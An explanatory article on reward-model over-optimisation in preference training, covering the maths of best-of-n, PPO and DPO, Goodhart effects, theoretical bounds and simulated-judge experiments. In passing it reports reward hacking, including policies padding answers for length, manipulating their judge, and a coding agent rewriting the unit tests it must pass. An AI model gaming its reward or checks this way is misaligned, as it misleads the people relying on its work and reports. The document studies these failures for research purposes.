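# Reward-model over-optimisation and open recipes for iterative preference learning

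## Reward models, preference training and how over-optimisation is defined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like the answer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is useful because people can judge many kinds of answer that nobody knows how to grade by rule. But because the score is only an estimate, a language model can raise it in ways that people do not value. If training goes far enough, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

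### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on good example answers. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. For any prompt x, this model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, written π₀ below, and any later change counts as drift from it.

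Human judgement comes in next. Raters struggle to give answers absolute marks but find it easier to pick the better of two, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, explain. Developers therefore sample two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn these choices into scores they nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

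P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so a score is only informative relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

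Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their reward model by taking an SFT model and adding one linear layer that outputs a single number. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the model scores both answers equally, the loss for the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

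A reward model can be about as good as a human rater and still have a systematic error. On news summaries, the larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained agreed with their labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But when labellers had edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of cases, against 76.4% for human evaluators. This bias towards length does little harm when the model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it becomes a problem when an optimiser searches for high scores.

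### The objective

Developers do not usually maximise the reward alone. They look for a policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that π writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same answers, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a helpful way to read it: if the new policy simply resamples from π₀ until the answer lands in some subset, the divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. Keeping only a subset that π₀ hits one time in twenty costs log 20, or 3 nats. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

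Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the text the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its exponentiated reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β amplifies differences in reward. At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7, while at β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A one-point error in the reward model has the same effect as one point of real quality, because the formula contains only the score. In practice, developers cannot compute Z(x) because it is a sum over all possible answers, so they approach the solution by other methods.

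### Best-of-n, PPO and DPO

Best-of-n is the simplest of these. It samples n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI found that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model.

Researchers can also calculate how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy. Rank all possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

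KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The value grows logarithmically, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 16 is off by less than 0.0005 nats. It is therefore safe to use at moderate n for long, open-ended answers,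 but not for yes-or-no questions.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy by updating its weights. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β·log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) from the score. The program then adjusts the weights to make answers with better-than-expected results more likely. "Proximal" refers to a restraint on how far each update may move the policy from its previous version, separate from the penalty on distance from π₀. PPO requires a lot of memory. Dong and colleagues note that it keeps four models loaded at once: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a critic that predicts the expected reward.

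Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it works well for tracking one method over time.

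Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

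DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. β log(π / π₀) acts as an implicit reward. At β = 0.1, a pair reaches a predicted preference of 73% only when the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has shifted by a factor of about 22,000, so fitting even moderate preferences can change the policy a lot. With ideal data and perfect optimisation, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy. But DPO learns from a finite set of judgements, and its implicit reward is as much a proxy as an explicit one.

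### Over-optimisation, overfitting and reward hacking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, which it could answer in one sentence. Early in training, the chatbot adds a remark about egg size, which some readers welcome. Later it adds a paragraph on saucepans, then a restatement of the question and some closing encouragement. Reader satisfaction rises with the first addition and falls with the later ones, but the score rises each time because the reward model learned from pairs in which the longer answer usually won.

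The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality people want. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the typical course of the true objective as "to get better, then get worse", and experiments with simulated judges have measured this pattern in detail. A gap between the two rewards is not over-optimisation if the true reward is still rising more slowly than the proxy, because further training still helps.

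Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a reward gain can come from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on WebGPT's human-labelled questions, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the reward gain remained, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, this model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO, though the judges were language models that may favour long answers. The study is strong evidence that a proxy reward can rise almost entirely because answers get longer, but it does not show the true reward falling.

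Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though Stiennon and colleagues called it overfitting in a figure caption. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy rewards even on prompts it wasn't trained on. Lambert points out that the policy has truly improved at the task it was set, and the task was slightly wrong. Scoring answers to new prompts with the same reward model would therefore reveal overfitting, but detecting over-optimisation requires a different judge.

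Reward hacking is the wider term, and its definitions vary. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that almost no proxies qualify over the set of all stochastic policies, because one of the two rewards must be constant unless the proxy merely rescales the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a test that real systems can pass or fail. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the SFT model, and hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. A policy that has passed its peak true reward but still beats the SFT model is therefore over-optimised, but not yet hacking the reward under their definition.

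The term "reward hacking" also covers behaviour that involves no learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length or flattery, reasoning that only looks sound, the weaknesses of a particular judge, or the test environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the unit tests it is supposed to pass. The survey treats over-optimisation as one of several manifestations of reward hacking.

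### Offline and online training

In offline training, developers collect every preference pair before training begins, using answers from π₀ or other models. In online training, they repeatedly sample answers from the current policy, obtain judgements on them, add the new pairs to the data and train again. PPO with a fixed reward model falls between the two. It samples new answers at every step, but scores them with a reward model trained on judgements of an earlier policy's answers.

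Offline data becomes less representative of the policy's answers as training changes the policy. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early assistant in which the average ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion. A dataset of a few hundred thousand answers from π₀ will hardly ever contain text that the trained policy writes routinely. The new text need not look strange, since a shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 250 tokens. But DPO's loss acts directly only on the answers in the dataset, and an explicit reward model has to extrapolate to answers unlike those in its training data. According to Wang and colleagues, reward models break down on such answers because superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

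Theorists express the problem as coverage, meaning how well the sampled answers represent those of the best policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem by Song and colleagues under which offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that rounds help because the first batch moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the comparisons in the next batch more informative, and the improvement compounds. To reach an error of ε, the number of samples an offline learner needs is proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, while the number online DPO needs is proportional to log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, those factors are 10,000 and about 5.

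The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and, more importantly, a judge whose choices follow the true preferences exactly. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) notes that when a reward model supplies the labels, fresh sampling closes the gap in coverage but leaves the reward model's bias in place. In one case reported by *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, this bias appears to have outweighed the benefit. With the same external reward model as labeller, offline DPO climbed to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps finding whatever the reward model overvalues and the next round of labels rewards it again. This is one comparison with one reward model, but open recipes for online training generally face the same risk, since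 they typically use a public reward model because human raters cost too much.

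## What theory predicts when a flawed reward is maximised

All learned reward models make errors, yet training against one usually improves answers at first. The true reward may then keep rising, level off or fall, depending on how the errors are distributed. Theorists have worked out what happens when the errors are random, when a few are enormous, and when they are larger on bad answers than on good ones.

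### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described four mechanisms behind the law, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models.

The regressional effect arises because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Similarly, a reward model with random errors tends to overrate its top-scoring answers.

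In the extremal effect, optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues give the bias towards length as an example, since a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher at lengths no rater saw.

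The causal effect occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because of a third factor. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like the regressional effect in their data, with missing gains rather than losses.

The adversarial effect involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly untrue, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In reward maximisation, the equivalent is a policy that deliberately manipulates its judge. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that the trends they measured might not hold in stronger ones. By 2026 Wang and colleagues were listing manipulation of the judge among the known forms of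 reward hacking. The theorems discussed below do not model such manipulation.

A single fault can fall into more than one category, as length does here. The categories are most useful for asking what would happen to the true reward if only one mechanism were at work.

### Independent noise causes a shortfall

The regressional case is simple enough to solve exactly. Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ² and τ². The covariance of V and U is then σ², and the variance of U is σ² + τ². For normal variables, the best prediction of V from U is a straight line whose slope is the first of these divided by the second:

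average of V at score u = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

With equal variances the slope is one half, so each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward.

If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance σ², proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2·σ. The highest of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so best-of-16 gains 2.5σ in proxy reward and 1.25σ in true reward. A perfect reward model would have gained 1.77σ. With best-of-1,000, the proxy gain is 4.6σ and the true gain is 2.3σ, so the true reward improves further even though it falls further short of what a perfect reward model would achieve.

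Because the slope is always positive, this kind of error cannot make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the formula. The true reward did fall in their experiments, so they inferred that another effect was present and thought it was mainly the extremal one.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. Halving each score's excess over the mean gives an accurate forecast of the true reward. But this correction doesn't change how the answers rank, so best-of-16 still picks the same answer and gains 1.25σ. Bayes' rule improves the choice only when the size of the errors varies between answers, because it then shrinks the less certain scores more.

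Since V = U − X, the average true reward at a given score is the score minus the average error at that score. The average true reward therefore falls wherever the average error grows by more than one point for each extra point of score. With normal noise of equal variance, the error grows by only half a point, so the average true reward still rises. This test applies directly to best-of-n and to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, since both reweight answers by score alone. PPO and DPO can also change which answers the policy gives at a particular score, which the test does not cover.

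### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the effect of reward-model errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, while normal and exponential distributions are not.

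Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. These large errors average 1,500 points. If a new policy raises the combined probability of these answers to 1% and leaves the others in their old proportions, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead gives errors above a million a probability of 1 in 100,000, the gain is still about 15 points, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. The true reward barely changes because nearly all of the policy's answers are the same as before.

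Light-tailed errors don't allow this. If the probability of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same two changes each gain about 10 points but require about 10 nats. Extreme errors are so rare in this case that raising their probability takes many nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies gain almost no true reward. The proof applies to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished answer. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome of training depends on its dynamics. They think an ordinary KL penalty would probably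 let both the reward and the divergence grow large, which leaves room for real gains. With a fixed cap on the divergence, they expect the true gain to be close to zero.

They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without bound as the penalty coefficient β shrinks to zero.

Heavy-tailed errors can also make the true reward rise and then fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studied a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an independent error that follows a power law. As selection favoured higher scores, the average true reward rose, then dropped sharply and returned to its starting value. Good answers are more likely than poor ones to reach moderately high scores, but almost all extreme scores come from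 huge errors, which are equally likely on good and poor answers.

In this setting, the safe amount of selection is surprisingly small. If the overall correlation between proxy and true reward is ρ, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that choosing a smaller share than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of answers can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.99, that share is the top 14%, or about best-of-7.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to normal. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of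 the possible texts, so rarer and larger errors remain possible. Still, heavy tails look like a poor explanation for the over-optimisation that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

### How much gain the data can support

The results so far take the reward model's error as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward any training method could gain from a fixed number of comparisons.

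The model reduces the problem to choosing from a list. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, each response is admissible with probability p, independently of the others. Annotators have compared M pairs of responses, which were picked without knowledge of the rewards or of which responses the prompt would admit. The reference policy chooses without information about reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons when it chooses, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

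One limit on the gain comes from the divergence. For any distributions P and Q and any quantity f, the following inequality holds:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q).

Let Q describe the reference policy's choices and P the trained policy's, and set f = t·(reward − μ) for some positive number t. Rewards are normal under Q, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

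gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the tightest version, at t = √(2K)/σ, is

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

A budget of 2 nats therefore allows at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ. The argument does not involve a reward model, so the limit would apply even to a policy optimised against the true rewards.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected reward remains μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible for a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, or settle for μ if none of them beats it. Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

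average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best t, as before, gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The lower of the two limits applies. The data limit remains the same if annotators make random mistakes of the Bradley-Terry kind.

If p = 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 2,000 and the data ceiling is 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by about 0.6σ, to 4.5σ. The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), which is 7.6 nats for the smaller dataset and 9.9 for the larger. More divergence beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling.

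The parameter p represents how much judgements made for one prompt help with another. At p = 1, every compared response would be a candidate answer to every prompt. At p = 0.000001, 100,000 comparisons would support a gain of at most 0.6σ. Real prompts seldom share whole answers, so p stands for whatever a reward model can carry over from one prompt to the next. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylised measure, and a developer could not count it directly in a dataset.

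The ceilings are also poor forecasts. To show that gains of this general form are achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The gain from this design comes within a factor of √2 of the data ceiling as the data grows without limit, but it is much further away at ordinary sizes. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the set contains 447 responses, of which between four and five are admissible on average. The best of so few lies only about 1σ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 3.9σ. The theory is more useful for predicting that the gain grows slowly, with √log M, which closely fits their experiments with a simulated judge.

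The proof uses the posterior mean as the proxy, which is the average true reward of a response given all the comparisons. Any policy that relies on the same comparisons then has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward. Maximising this proxy harder therefore cannot lower the expected true reward or make it fall short of the expected proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a divergence budget risks over-optimisation, but with their proxy the true reward would level off rather than fall.

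That guarantee requires the correct prior distribution of rewards, which is not assured for a neural network trained on preference pairs. The theory also assumes that the annotators' pairs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover online training.

### What a decline requires

Independent errors can make the true reward peak and then fall, as the power-law example showed, but they cannot push it below the reference policy's level. An answer with true reward v passes a threshold u if its error is at least u − v. If errors have the same distribution on all answers, a better answer is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The same reasoning covers best-of-n and any other method that favours higher scores. Independent error can therefore cause over-optimisation, but not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues propose to define it, which requires a result worse than the reference policy.

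The true reward can end up below its starting level only if the error depends on the quality of the answer. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analysed the case where the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true reward then changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) per point of proxy reward. If a is larger than b, as they assume, this slope is always positive. The slope can be negative if the error varies more than the true reward and has a strong negative correlation with it. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a slope of −0.25. Because the slope is constant, the true reward then falls from the start. For it to rise and then fall, the slope would have to change with the proxy reward.

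One such relationship appears in an example by Kwa and colleagues. The true reward has mean 0 and variance 1. For answers between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, while answers outside that range have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, the true reward averages 0.74 among answers that score at least 1 and only 0.34 among those that score at least 3, because most of the very high scores belong to mediocre answers with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average returns to 0 in the limit. It in fact climbs slowly towards 1, since the better mediocre answers need less luck, but it never grows without bound as it would with independent error.)

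El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case. The error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then lowers the average true reward without limit. Checking a reward model's average accuracy separately on good and bad answers would not reveal the problem.

Heavier tails are not always worse, because the outcome depends as much on how errors relate to true reward as on how large they can be. In another example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly on answers with low true reward, and selection drives the true reward to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail.

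In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes. They compare choosing a policy with no information to fully maximising a reward function unrelated to the true one. A robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and do little harm, while a superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange its surroundings drastically. Under their conditions, a proxy is safe to maximise fully only if it contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the same proxy valuable.

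Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to Marklund and colleagues', but the two differ in how much harm a useless proxy does. In Aouad and colleagues' model, choosing from the list of responses without information yields the same average reward as the reference policy, so a useless proxy does no harm. In Marklund and colleagues' setting, a useless proxy leads a capable agent to outcomes much worse than doing nothing. Language models resemble this second setting in that a fine-tuned model's answers are far better than most possible strings of text, so moving the policy away from them in the wrong direction could make its answers much worse. But Marklund and colleagues' agent is under no KL limit, so their result does not show how soon the losses would begin.

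### Selection from many samples

A reward model with a very small average error can fail even with best-of-n, the easiest method to analyse. Suppose it scores answers perfectly except for one in 10,000, a bad answer that it ranks above all the others. Best-of-10 then selects a bad answer on about 0.1% of prompts, best-of-10,000 on 63% and best-of-100,000 on nearly all. The error on each bad answer can be small in absolute terms, as long as it is large enough to rank that answer first.

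Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general limit. They measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on the reference policy's answers. They measure coverage by C, the average of π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over answers from a better policy π* that one would like to match. For any selection method, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of that policy's by at least

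¼ · √(C · ε²).

If π* resamples from π₀ until it gets an answer in the best 1%, C is 100. With ε = 0.1, the guaranteed worst-case shortfall is then 0.25, where rewards can range from 0 to 1. For policies of this kind, C equals exp(KL), so each extra nat of divergence multiplies the bound by about 1.65. The bound describes the worst case over all errors of a given average size, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error may make the bounds too pessimistic.

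They also proved that best-of-n can reach the best achievable result if n is well chosen and the reference policy covers good answers very evenly, but that it gets worse once n passes a threshold. Their alternative penalises answers more strongly if their probability would rise a lot, and its guarantee does not weaken as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle, known as pessimism, by selecting answers more cautiously when their rewards are uncertain.

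In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) rank answers by proxy reward and study how the average true reward changes with n. Their theorem allows it to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable, but the theorem also allows a steady rise.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is good only if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance of a good answer is then 40% for a single sample, 61% for best-of-3, 5% for best-of-50 and 99% for best-of-5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank increases. Without that condition, a developer who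 stops at the first decline may miss a later, higher peak.

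## Experiments with a simulated judge: one round of training

The theorems leave open whether a real language model's true reward will rise, level off or fall. Measuring it with human raters is expensive because a whole curve needs many measurements, and each measurement needs many judgements to detect the small differences between stages of training. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the human raters with a large reward model. Other researchers have since done the same with larger models.

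### A reward model as the judge

The gold reward model stands in for the raters, and its score counts as the true reward. Researchers use it to label pairs of answers, then train a proxy reward model on those labels. They optimise a policy against the proxy and score the policy's answers with the gold model. The policy never trains on the gold score, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model's judgements.

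Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad mix of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team held back 10,000 of them to test the proxies.

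In every pair, the preferred answer was the one with the higher gold score, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human raters. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

### The two curves

KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root, d, behaves more like a distance. Plotted against d, the average gold score R rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the results:

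best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they fade. (This β is different from the penalty coefficient β in the training objective.) Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying candidates rather than deriving them. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

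Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β),

and putting this back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gains have vanished entirely at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

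d = exp(α/β − 1),

with a height of β · exp(α/β − 1). The gains vanish at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Suppose that best-of-n has the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. The gold score then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Increasing n to 60,000, or 10 nats, lowers the score only to 0.93. Going past the peak with best-of-n lowers the score only slightly in this example because each further nat requires 2.7 times as many samples.

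If reinforcement learning has α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, which are also invented values, the score peaks at 1.11 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats. At 100 nats it has fallen to 1.05.

This second peak's position is very sensitive to β. If β is 25% higher, the best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 to 4 nats and drops to 0.80. The same change moves the reinforcement-learning peak from 55 to 16 nats and lowers it to 0.76. A developer who still trained to 55 nats, because that had worked with a slightly better reward model, would get a score of 0.55.

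Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested its predictions by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new measurements agreed well with the curve. They also checked that the reinforcement-learning formula extrapolates from low to high divergence, but they had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose that formula. They used it to forecast the benefit of repeated rounds of feedback, but did not test the forecast.

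The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. It grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted poorly and the fits underestimated the score at high divergence. The formulas are therefore better at predicting answer quality than at predicting how misleading the proxy will be.

Gao and colleagues attributed the β term mostly to the extremal effect, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to the regressional effect. When a reader of their online summary objected that the effects need not separate so neatly, they replied that simple noise can be separated out but the rest is "a bit blurry".

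### Better reward models

To measure the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues trained proxies of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons each and optimised the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early gains, but the gains continued for longer and peaked higher.

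*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar benefit without a gold model, from experiments that trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy had the highest style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark.

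More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size hardly beat chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so the proxy needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they warned that it could be specific to their setup.

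*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of data by the share of the proxy gain that is not matched by a gain in the gold score. If the proxy score rises by two standard deviations and the gold score by one, that share is 50%. The proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold score was the average from two models with 8 billion parameters each. Under best-of-64, the unmatched share was 42% with 5,000 training pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

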